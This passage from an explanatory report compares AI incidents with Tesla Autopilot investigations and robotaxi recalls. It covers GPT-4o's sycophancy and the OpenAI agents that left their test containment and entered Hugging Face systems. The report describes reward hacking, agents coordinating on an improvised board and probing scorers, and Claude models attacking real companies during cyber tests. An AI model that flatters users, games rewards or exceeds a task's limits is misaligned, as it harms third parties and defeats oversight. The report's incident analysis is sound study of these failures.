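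Anthropic corrected the routing, withdrew the faulty changes and switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens, which is slightly less efficient. It also added tests for unexpected characters and began building evaluations that run continuously on live systems. None of this required retraining a model. The engineers confirmed the compiler bug in Haiku 3.5. They could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4, so the diagnosis is less certain there, but they withdrew the change as a precaution.

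### An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

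In its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, it published a far more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The programmer Willison (2025) compared the second account to a good outage postmortem, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug".

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

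An invented example shows how that can happen. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' clicks, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If clicks count *w* times as much as the main signal, the totals are 0.8 + 0.5*w* for the frank answer and 0.6 + 0.9*w* for the flattering one. When *w* exceeds 0.5, training favours the flattering answer, even though the frank answer still scores higher on the main signal.

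The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the flattery. The evidence about which part of the update was responsible is weaker. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It could have tested the click signal's role by retraining the model without it and measuring the flattery again, but it reports no such comparison.

The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also liked it. But the trial measured clicks and preferences, which were similar to the signal that training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to pass. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and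 to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

GPT-4o was working as trained, judging by its released weights, but it malfunctioned by the standard of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI and Anthropic both repaired much of the damage by going back to an earlier version, so an investigator can't infer the kind of failure from a successful rollback. The investigator can identify it by running the same weights on a correct implementation, which would eliminate Claude's stray Thai characters but not GPT-4o's flattery.

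### OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents, language models that carry out long tasks using software tools, on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The first disclosure, by OpenAI (2026) on 21 July, had "security incident" in its title. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as also saying that the models had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, identifies causes in the containment, the tasks and the training.

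The containment failed because software the agents shared had unknown vulnerabilities, and because the agents could reach other services even though direct internet access was blocked. People also failed to act on warnings. In late June, on-call staff advised that an evaluation that had set off an alert did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made such missed warnings its main finding.

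The tasks contributed because some were apparently impossible. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, so, task for task, they came up about 47 times as often as the rest. But OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. Agents with impossible tasks may have joined more often only because they worked longer, and the figures don't separate the two effects.

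OpenAI found that its training had previously rewarded similar behaviour, which it calls reward hacking (specification gaming by a trained model). In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a reward, which made such behaviour more likely in future. When OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from past training runs, it found that cheating and out-of-scope probing had increased as training went on. Unauthorised communication between agents had stayed about as frequent but become more serious.

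The rewards are direct evidence, and the increase is what one would expect if they had an effect, though it could also have other causes, such as harder tasks later in the run. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of events. This is barely compatible with its findings about training, because OpenAI also reports that some of the contributing factors had been becoming more common for weeks.

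OpenAI admits that some training tasks were misconfigured. The expected tools were missing or broken, so an agent could not solve the task in the intended way, but it still got the reward if it found another way. Here a bug helped produce a trained disposition. The case resembles the picture-loading bug that left an intact classifier unable to recognise overturned vehicles, except that this bug caused the model to learn something rather than miss something.

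OpenAI also found that the system prompt and surrounding software its customers use could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. The sparse research prompts were therefore probably part of the cause. However, the experiment may not have used the internal model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. A prompt can also suppress a tendency without removing it.

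### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

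The investigators found little fault with the instructions, which told each agent to exploit only one specified weakness in its assigned target. In their written reasoning, the agents often described the attack as outside the task, and the investigators found no case in which an agent concluded that it was allowed. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided not to take part. Misunderstood instructions are therefore a poor explanation for the attack, although this finding rests on automated searches of 10 to 30 transcripts, and the investigators warn that the OpenAI model they used for most of the analysis made errors.

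They agree with OpenAI that the benchmark contributed. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible to solve as intended, whereas OpenAI found that no model had solved 22 per cent. The figures may differ because OpenAI's version of the test accepted correct answers without checking how the agent had obtained them.

The two reports differ on the agents' aim. OpenAI writes that they were looking for solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that most were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Both are ways of earning a reward without doing the task, so training could explain either. The difference matters for the remedy because models trained only to stop copying answers might remain just as likely to tamper with a scorer.

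The investigators could not test whether training explained the behaviour. OpenAI had asked them to consider whether the benchmark had contributed, but the agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour. The evidence on training therefore comes from OpenAI alone, while the evidence on the tasks and instructions has some independent support. OpenAI had little reason to invent a finding against its own methods, but outsiders can't judge whether it found everything. According to The Decoder, shortly before the investigation began, METR had itself called for independent investigators to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the planned fixes would address it.

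### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, six of 141,006 runs were affected, or about one in 23,500. Claude may never have come across a real system in many of the other runs, so this rate doesn't measure how often it would attack one if it could.

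Irregular, an outside company, ran the test environment. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected, and the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. The prompts gave the models some reason to treat whatever they reached as simulated, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no such reason.

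A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said that the models accessed the internet "due to a misconfiguration inside a third-party evaluation environment". Read literally, this explains how they got online but not what they did there. Other accounts were less precise. Nolan (2026) wrote that the models "broke out", which suggests that they defeated a barrier, although the barrier was missing. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes the event to a "malfunction" of the models. The test environment certainly malfunctioned, because it was supposed to be isolated and was not. Whether the models also malfunctioned depends on whether they are judged by the test's goal of breaking into systems or by the limits that its designers took for granted.

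### The dispute over "misconfiguration"

Developers have good reasons to call an incident a misconfiguration. An engineer can confirm and correct a misconfiguration at once, whereas tracing a disposition through training takes weeks or months. Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it noticed that models might have had internet access, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. It had also deliberately switched off the cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do, and had asked them to break into something. Anthropic wasn't using the word simply to blame Irregular, since it said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

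But for the open connection to cause harm, the model also had to carry on after signs appeared that its targets were real. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the three Claude models behaved differently from one another at that point. The open connection cannot explain the difference, but the models' training might. The tests might too, because each model had a different scenario and the signs may have been plainer in one than in another. Anthropic could investigate this by running all three models through the same scenario on a simulated internet, with and without the false statement about access.

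A separate incident is harder to attribute to configuration. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic itself noted this contrast with the other incidents, and at the end of August it was still analysing both sets. Customers also give agents internet access on purpose, so if the tendency to exceed the task comes from training, closing an accidental connection in a test would not protect them.

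## The Tesla Autopilot findings of 2017 and 2023

OpenAI and Anthropic set their own standards for judging their models, but American car makers have less choice. The Safety Act, the main federal law on vehicle safety, requires a maker to recall vehicles with a safety defect, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if the maker does not act. NHTSA has carried out two large investigations of Autopilot, a Tesla system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. It closed the first in January 2017 without identifying a defect. The second led Tesla to recall more than two million cars in December 2023. Each covered a fatal crash in which a Tesla hit a lorry crossing its path in plain view, and NHTSA did not report a broken part in either investigation.

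### The legal test

The Act's definition of "defect" is circular, so most of the test comes from court decisions. The main ones came from a federal appeals court in Washington, and lawyers call them by the products in dispute. NHTSA (2016) summarised the case law in Enforcement Guidance Bulletin 2016-02, issued in September 2016 while the first Autopilot investigation was under way. The bulletin has no legal force of its own.

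In *Wheels* (1975), the court held that a vehicle or part is defective if it is "subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation". The regulator does not have to find an engineering cause and can rely on the record of failures in use alone. A number is significant if it is more than trivial ("non-de minimis"), even if it is a small share of all the vehicles. Whether it is significant depends on how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail, how much the vehicle's safety depends on the part, and how much harm a failure does. For example, if 40 wheels broke on 200,000 lorries, the rate would be 0.02 per cent, but a court could still call that significant because a lorry that loses a wheel is hard to control.

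Normal operation includes "ordinary abuse", the court's term for misuse that a maker can reasonably foresee. The judges wrote that the Act also protects an owner who is "lackadaisical" and neglects maintenance. A maker therefore can't defend a product simply by showing that injured drivers ignored the manual.

*X-Cars* (1988) allows the regulator to compare a vehicle's failure rate with the rates of similar vehicles. In *Carburetors* (1977), the court looked at future risk, because the Act is meant to prevent injuries. A defect generally poses an unreasonable risk if it is likely to cause a non-negligible number of future crashes, injuries or deaths. If the hazard is as serious as an engine fire, even an "exceedingly small" number is enough.

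This test suits learned systems in one respect, because nobody has to locate a fault among millions of weights. But it doesn't define what counts as a failure. A wheel that breaks has failed by any standard, whereas an automatic brake that doesn't respond to a crossing lorry has failed only if it was supposed to brake for crossing lorries.

NHTSA also wrote that once somebody knows the cause of a software hazard, a defect exists even if no failure has happened yet. It can hardly have meant this literally, since that would make every known limit of every emergency brake a defect, and it accepted in the same bulletin that manufacturers need not build vehicles that "never fail". NHTSA still has to judge whether the risk is unreasonable.

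In a passage that closely fits Autopilot, the bulletin states that a semi-autonomous system may pose an unreasonable risk if it lets drivers give up control but does not adequately allow for foreseeable situations in which an inattentive driver must retake control. NHTSA published the bulletin four months before closing its first Autopilot investigation.

### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, a 2015 Tesla Model S driving on Autopilot west of Williston, Florida, hit a tractor-trailer that was crossing the highway at an intersection without traffic lights. The crash killed the Tesla's driver. The day was clear and the road was dry. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the closing report of its Office of Defects Investigation, the automatic emergency braking system gave no warning and did not brake, and the driver neither braked nor steered. His last recorded action, less than two minutes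 before the crash, was to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph (119 km/h). NHTSA's reconstruction indicated that he should have been able to see the trailer for at least seven seconds, during which a car at that speed covers about 230 metres.

NHTSA opened investigation PE16-007 in June and sent Tesla a letter with ten requests for information in July (NHTSA, 2016). The letter defined the "alleged defect" as crashes that people attributed to a collision warning or automatic braking that "did not occur when expected". NHTSA asked how the system recognised and classified objects, how it filtered out false alarms, and when it could first have recognised the danger at Williston. None of the requests mentioned training data.

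The closing report instead describes systems that "may not function as designed". The two wordings imply different standards. A driver may well expect an emergency brake to stop for a lorry, but a brake that fails to stop for a lorry seen from the side departs from its design only if the design covers that case.

### How NHTSA arrived at "no defect"

Tesla's emergency braking system used a camera and a radar, and it braked only if both detected a threat. This rule reduces needless braking. Suppose the sensors' errors are independent. If each sensor wrongly reports an obstacle in one of every 1,000 harmless situations, the car brakes needlessly in about one in a million. But if each detects 95 per cent of real obstacles, together they confirm only about 90 per cent, and the car never brakes for anything that either sensor always misses.

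The design of the system could explain why both sensors missed the trailer at Williston. The camera used Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip, which classified objects using a large dataset of pictures of the rear of vehicles. NHTSA explained in footnote 8 that the side of a tractor-trailer "would not be a 'true' target" in that dataset. On this account, the camera system was working as trained. The radar was meant for vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla, and the trailer was moving across its path. The explanation is based on how the system was built, since NHTSA did not report replaying the crash pictures or testing the classifier with altered ones.

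Automatic brakes were known to have trouble with crossing traffic. In a project that NHTSA sponsored between 2007 and 2011, researchers tested them against vehicles approaching from the side. The brakes did not respond reliably in any configuration, and they usually recognised the other vehicle very late or not at all. The researchers also worried that making the brakes respond to crossing traffic would cause more needless braking.

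After the crash, NHTSA tested a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 on a track behind a stopped vehicle, a slower one and one that was braking. It ran these tests with the driver in control, with adaptive cruise control on, and with both adaptive cruise control and automatic steering on. Both cars avoided a collision in most of these tests. But neither car responded effectively when a realistic dummy vehicle crossed its path or turned across it.

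NHTSA also asked a dozen car makers and several major suppliers whether their brakes had improved since the research project. None reported a system in cars up to the 2016 model year that was meant to brake for crossing traffic. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had designed its brake for rear-end collisions, in line with the state of the art, and that crossing collisions were "outside the expected performance capabilities of the system". It therefore identified no defect and no incident in which the systems had failed to perform as designed.

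In the July letter, "expected" could include what drivers expected, but in the conclusion it referred only to what the industry's engineers expected. A driver could not easily have learned the engineers' view from Tesla's manual. NHTSA noted that BMW's manual warned that its cruise control does not slow down for cross traffic, whereas Tesla's listed a few examples and added that the features might fail "for many other reasons". NHTSA conceded that Tesla's information was "perhaps not as specific as it could be".

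The design's limits were also less clear than "rear-end collisions" suggests. According to another footnote, when the cruise control was on, Tesla had designed the system to avoid pedestrians and stationary objects in the car's path as well. A trailer crossing the road is neither, but it is a large object in the car's path. Whether the crash fell outside the design therefore depended on how narrowly one described the trailer. A maker's claim that nobody could have foreseen an overturned caravan depends on the description in the same way.

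The survey is good evidence that Tesla could not quickly have added a braking ability that no competitor had. It is weaker evidence that the risk was reasonable, because a comparison with other makers cannot reveal a danger that all their products share. Even without better perception, Tesla could have prevented drivers from using automatic steering on roads with crossing traffic. The manual restricted the feature to highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers switch it on anywhere. The car apparently had some information about the kind of road it was on, since this affected the timing of its warnings. NHTSA listed such restrictions among the measures that designers of these systems should consider.

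### Misuse in the 2017 report

Under *Wheels*, the brake could be defective even if it performed as designed, because drivers' inattention could be ordinary abuse. NHTSA accepted this and cited the case. It called distractions of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable" and ordered Tesla to explain what misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention, fall asleep or become incapacitated, and had tested countermeasures and built them into the product. NHTSA concluded that Tesla appeared to have addressed the unreasonable risk.

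The main countermeasure was a check for hands on the steering wheel. The car measured small turning forces on the wheel and showed a visual warning after a period without them. If the driver didn't respond, a chime sounded 15 seconds later, and a louder one 10 seconds after that. After 5 more seconds the car began to slow down. In September 2016 Tesla revised the timing of the warnings and added a "strike-out", which switched Autopilot off for the rest of the journey if the driver didn't respond adequately to the alerts.

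These intervals were too long for a crash like Williston. Even if the visual warning had appeared when the trailer came into view, the car would have hit it about eight seconds before the first chime. Hand pressure is also a poor measure of attention, because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone. NHTSA examined whether Tesla had considered and addressed misuse. The agency presented no evidence that the measures kept drivers attentive, and the strike-out had existed for only four months. The National Transportation Safety Board, which looks for causes rather than defects, later criticised the design for permitting prolonged inattention.

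NHTSA had some reason to be cautious. The investigation covered 43,781 cars, and the tally at the top of the closing report shows no complaints, crashes or deaths, apparently because NHTSA did not count the Williston crash as a failure of the alleged kind. NHTSA also had data on other Autopilot crashes in which airbags deployed, and found that in most of the incidents the system and the driver had less than three seconds to react. These figures suggested that long inattention was unusual.

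NHTSA added that closing the investigation "does not constitute a finding by NHTSA that no safety-related defect exists". This reservation is standard. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that NHTSA made the same one in April 2026, when it closed an investigation of a feature for moving parked Teslas by smartphone. The 2017 report therefore supports Tesla less than a ruling that Autopilot was safe would have. It also did not prevent a Florida jury from holding Tesla partly responsible for another Autopilot death in the 2025 Benavides case.

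### The 40 per cent fall in crashes

In the 2017 report, NHTSA also used mileage and airbag data from Tesla to calculate that the cars' crash rate had fallen by almost 40 per cent after they received Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. Two footnotes greatly limit what this figure can prove. Only about a third of the cars had driven any distance before Autopilot was installed, and the rates covered all miles, whether or not Autopilot was on.

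An invented example shows how such a fall can appear even if Autosteer has no effect. Suppose an older group of cars has 1.5 crashes per million miles both before and after installation, while a newer group, which had Autosteer from the start, has 0.8. The older cars drive 10 million miles before installation and 10 million after, with 15 crashes in each period. The newer cars drive 40 million miles and have 32 crashes. The overall rate falls from 1.5 before installation to 0.94 after, or by 37 per cent, only because safer cars have joined the comparison. Tesla had also been improving the emergency brake through software updates since October 2015, so even a real fall might not have come from Autosteer.

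Figures of this kind also miss many crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) points out that Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and that only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police involve an airbag. That criticism concerned Tesla's later data, but the 2017 rates counted airbag crashes too. The undercount probably matters less for the 2017 rates than the choice of cars and miles, because an undercount that is the same before and after installation does not change the percentage fall.

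Even a sound estimate would not have settled the legal question. A system that prevents many crashes can still cause a significant number of others, and *Wheels* has no rule for weighing the crashes prevented against those caused. NHTSA did not mention the 40 per cent figure in its conclusion. The argument over Tesla's statistics has since moved to its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving. In a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) published in June, Tesla is accused of promoting that system with misleading and incomplete safety figures.

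### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

In August 2021 NHTSA opened a new investigation after eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, in June 2022. The agency was now asking whether Autopilot's controls did enough to keep drivers engaged.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. Investigators studied video, data logs and event recorders in depth for 446 of them, which happened from January 2018 to August 2022. Tesla reported the other 510, from the following year, under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers to report such crashes. For these, investigators relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions and had video and logs for only some.

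| Kind of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of control on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off the steering without meaning to | 111 | 0 |
| Set aside | 489 | 16 |

The crashes set aside included 165 in which another vehicle was at fault, 131 with too little information, 81 that were unrelated or happened without Autopilot fully on, and 75 that involved a test version of Full Self-Driving. That left 467, about half of the total. The 13 fatal frontal crashes killed 14 people.

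For 109 of the frontal crashes in the detailed group, the investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard before the crash. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, or 54 per cent, including 19 in which it was visible for more than ten. It was visible for between two and five seconds in another 42, and for less than two seconds in only 8. Another 34 frontal crashes in the group lacked good enough data. The share with at least five seconds would be 41 per cent if none of these crashes met that threshold, and 65 per cent if all of them did.

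These results are hard to reconcile with the 2017 findings, which made long inattention seem exceptional, although the samples differ. The 2017 sample included cars that other vehicles had struck, while the later one included only Teslas that hit something ahead. The investigators could also reconstruct the driver's response in 135 incidents. In 82 per cent of these, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

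Drivers who looked up in time are mostly missing from these figures because they did not crash. We therefore cannot tell from the figures how often people on Autopilot stop paying attention, or whether they do so more than other drivers. But the test in *Wheels* is a significant number of failures, which can be shown without knowing the rate. The most damaging observation for Tesla was that the drivers who crashed had met its own criteria for engagement, as checked by the car, and still did not react to hazards in front of them.

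One of the cases closely resembles Williston. In a fatal crash in July 2023, a 2023 Model Y on a rural highway near Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the trailer in time to avoid it.

### Weak supervision and permissive operation

NHTSA found that Tesla's Autopilot was easy to switch on and took over much of the driving, but had a weak system for keeping drivers engaged. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the analysis that April, calls the result a "critical safety gap" between what drivers thought the system could do and what it could do. In the agency's view, this gap led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

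A comparison with competitors supported the finding. In 2017, NHTSA had compared emergency braking systems and found Tesla's ordinary. This time it compared how systems share the driving with a person, and found Tesla to be an "industry outlier". Drivers who tried to correct Autopilot's steering felt resistance, and if they persisted, the automatic steering switched off. The other systems tested paused while the driver steered and then resumed automatically. Tesla's design can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, and it helps explain the 111 accidental deactivations, in which the cruise control stayed on after the automatic steering had stopped.

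NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control, whereas other makers mostly use words such as "assist" or "team". In 2017 the agency had declared the name outside the scope of its investigation. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found in December 2025 that Tesla's use of the name in marketing was misleading and broke state law. Tesla then stopped using the name in its California marketing, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

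The comparison was limited because Tesla's cars reported many crashes automatically, while most competitors relied on customers to file claims. A simple count would therefore have made Tesla look worse. NHTSA knew this and wrote that it had not relied on such a count alone. It also examined the circumstances of each crash and the design of each system. NHTSA's comparison with peers was looser than the one in *X-Cars*, where failure rates could be compared, although differences in design do not depend on who reports crashes.

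### The recall and Tesla's objection

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in meetings between October and December 2023. On 12 December Tesla filed recall 23V-838, which covered 2,031,220 cars, going back to 2012 models. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the defect was that Autosteer's controls might not, in certain circumstances, be prominent or extensive enough "to prevent driver misuse". Tesla estimated that 100 per cent of the cars had the defect, named the affected component as "Vehicle Software" and did not report a cause.

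Tesla wrote that it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars "in the interest of resolving" the investigation. It also stressed that the driver is responsible for the vehicle at all times. NHTSA later called the recall a "safety defect finding" and claimed that its own work aligned with Tesla's conclusion. Both accounts are partly right, since Tesla formally declared a defect but rejected the reasoning behind it. No court tested that reasoning, because NHTSA never had to order the recall.

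The cars received the remedy as a free software update over the air. A letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), lists its five parts:

- an optional setting that lets drivers start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk, and switches off the cruise control as well as the steering if the driver overrides the steering
- stricter checks on drivers when the car approaches traffic lights or signs away from highways
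- closer monitoring just after a driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- larger warnings, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y.

None of these measures affects what the car can recognise. A Tesla with the full remedy could still miss the side of a trailer, but its driver would be somewhat more likely to be watching the road.

### What changed after 2017 and what did not

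The law was the same in both investigations, but NHTSA had more evidence in the second. The *Wheels* test was decades old, and the 2016 bulletin already contained the passage on inattentive drivers. In 2017 NHTSA's case centred on one fatal crash, with a limited set of other incidents. By 2023 it had 467 relevant crashes and logs that often recorded how the driver had responded. It could also see that the countermeasures it had accepted in 2017 had not stopped the same kinds of crash, which had continued for years in every Tesla model and hardware version.

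NHTSA had also changed what it examined, from whether the emergency brake did what its designers intended, its main concern in 2017, to the driver and the car together in 2023. It may be tolerable for a brake to be unable to recognise a crossing lorry, or for a driver to look away occasionally, but the brake's limit becomes far more dangerous when the product encourages the driver to look away. The motorway assistant in ISO 21448 involves the same combination.

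The standard for misuse became stricter in practice. Tesla satisfied NHTSA in 2017 by showing that it had foreseen misuse and designed countermeasures. In 2023 the countermeasures also had to work. The stricter standard seems closer to the test in *Wheels*, which depends on the failures that occur in use rather than on how carefully the maker prepared. NHTSA could perhaps have seen part of the problem in 2017 by comparing the 15 seconds before the first chime with the seven seconds the driver had at Williston. It is less clear that one such crash would have amounted to a significant number of failures.

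NHTSA did not change how it treated the learned perception system. In 2017 it accepted the classifier's inability to identify the sides of trailers as a limit of the technology. In 2024 it again accepted that some situations fall "outside of Autopilot's object or event detection response capabilities", and blamed the crashes on the failure to keep the driver ready for them. It did not publish an explanation of why the car at Warrenton failed to detect the trailer, or require Tesla to train the system on more images of lorries crossing the road.

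There are good practical reasons for this. Nobody can write a complete specification for recognising every obstacle, but a regulator can specify how soon a warning must come and test whether it does. Competitors' monitoring also showed that Tesla could do better, which gave NHTSA something like a reasonable alternative design. And if a driver supervises the system effectively, a missed object need not lead to a crash, so the remaining risk may be acceptable without changing the classifier.

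But the argument assumes that people can supervise a machine that rarely needs correcting. If many drivers stay inattentive even with good monitoring, improving the car's perception may work better, and a recall limited to the controls won't do that. Tesla's updates suggest that some of the risk lay in how the car drove. Outside the recall, it released one update to reduce crashes from aquaplaning and another to reduce high-speed collisions in lanes that force a turn. NHTSA asked Tesla why these were not part of the recall.

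NHTSA chose to focus on the driver controls, though it also had the power to investigate how the driving system itself performs. In October 2024 it opened an investigation into whether Full Self-Driving can detect and respond to poor visibility, and it has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis.

### The question of whether the remedy works

On 25 April 2024, the day it closed EA22-002, NHTSA opened recall query RQ24009 to assess whether the remedy was adequate. It had already found 20 crashes of the three relevant kinds in cars with the new software. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved slippery roads and five followed an accidental deactivation. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) for the query lists no injuries or deaths among them.

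Twenty crashes show that the remedy did not eliminate the problem, but not whether it helped. In the last year of the earlier analysis, NHTSA had counted 216 such crashes, or about 18 a month. Twenty in four and a half months is a much lower rate, but the counts are probably not comparable, because the later one was preliminary and many cars received the update only after weeks or months. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly miles driven on Autopilot with and without the remedy, which would allow a fairer comparison.

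The other concerns do not depend on crash counts. When NHTSA's test centre covered the camera that watches the driver, it found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. This matters for cars without such a camera, but it does not show how the remedy works when the camera can see the driver. The setting meant to prevent accidental deactivations was off by default in cars already on the road. Owners had to find it in a menu, so those who never learned of it were unlikely to be protected, and a driver could switch it off again while driving.

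By the end of January, 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 per cent, had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure whether drivers pay more attention. The query still appears to be open in late 2026, more than two years after it began, since NHTSA seems to have published neither a closing report nor a finding that the remedy is inadequate. Tesla stopped supplying basic Autopilot as a standard feature of new cars in North America on 23 January 2026, according to electrive's *Autopilot debate* (2026), but the query still matters for the two million cars already sold with it.

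## Recalls of robotaxi and automated driving software

Nobody inside a robotaxi supervises the driving, so NHTSA cannot trace a crash to an inattentive driver as it did with Autopilot. If the car hits a pole or passes a stopped school bus, the regulator has to ask what was wrong with the software. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, have answered in a series of recall reports. Their answers are short and rarely show whether the error came from a rule, a map or a trained model.

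### What a Part 573 report asks for

*49 C.F.R. PART 573* requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of determining that one exists. On the standard form, the manufacturer states how many vehicles may have the defect, what the defect is, what caused it, which component is involved, how the company discovered it and what the remedy will be.

When recalling cars for a weak brake line, a car maker could report a part number, a supplier and the dates of a bad batch. It might estimate that 3 per cent of the cars have the defect and give a worn mould as the cause. The same form is an odd fit for a driving policy, the software that decides what the car does next. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on school buses, lists the component as the entire "5th Generation ADS" (automated driving system) and the part number as "N/A". The production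 dates are those of two software releases, and the share with the defect is 100 per cent because every car ran the same software. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) is more specific and names a "Collision Detection Subsystem".

Companies tend to leave the cause out of their recall reports. Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported", in its first report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), and in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). It left the space for the cause blank in the school-bus report and in both *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Cruise also entered "NR" in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023). Readers have to look for causes in the descriptions of the defects and events.

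| Recall | Vehicles | What happened | Stated defect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, April 2023 | 300 | A car hit a bus in San Francisco | Could mispredict how articulated vehicles move | New software |
| Cruise, November 2023 | 950 | A car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path | Could pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still | New software |
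| Waymo, February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit the same towed pickup truck within minutes | Could mispredict the motion of a vehicle towed at an angle | New software |
| Waymo, June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a wooden utility pole in an alley | Could hit a pole that had a low "damage score" and no hard road edge on the map | New software and map |
| Waymo, May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers | Collided because of how it detected barriers or how it responded | New software |
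| Waymo, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations for passing school buses | Could drive on while a bus still had its lights flashing or stop arm out | New software |
| Waymo, May 2026 | 3,791 | A car met flood water on a 40 mph road and kept going at reduced speed | Might slow but not stop for flood water on faster roads | Limits on where and when the cars drive, pending a final remedy |
| Waymo, July 2026 | 3,871 | 13 cars entered freeway construction zones | Gave priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both | New software and operational changes |

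### Programmed behaviour, wrong predictions and missing cases

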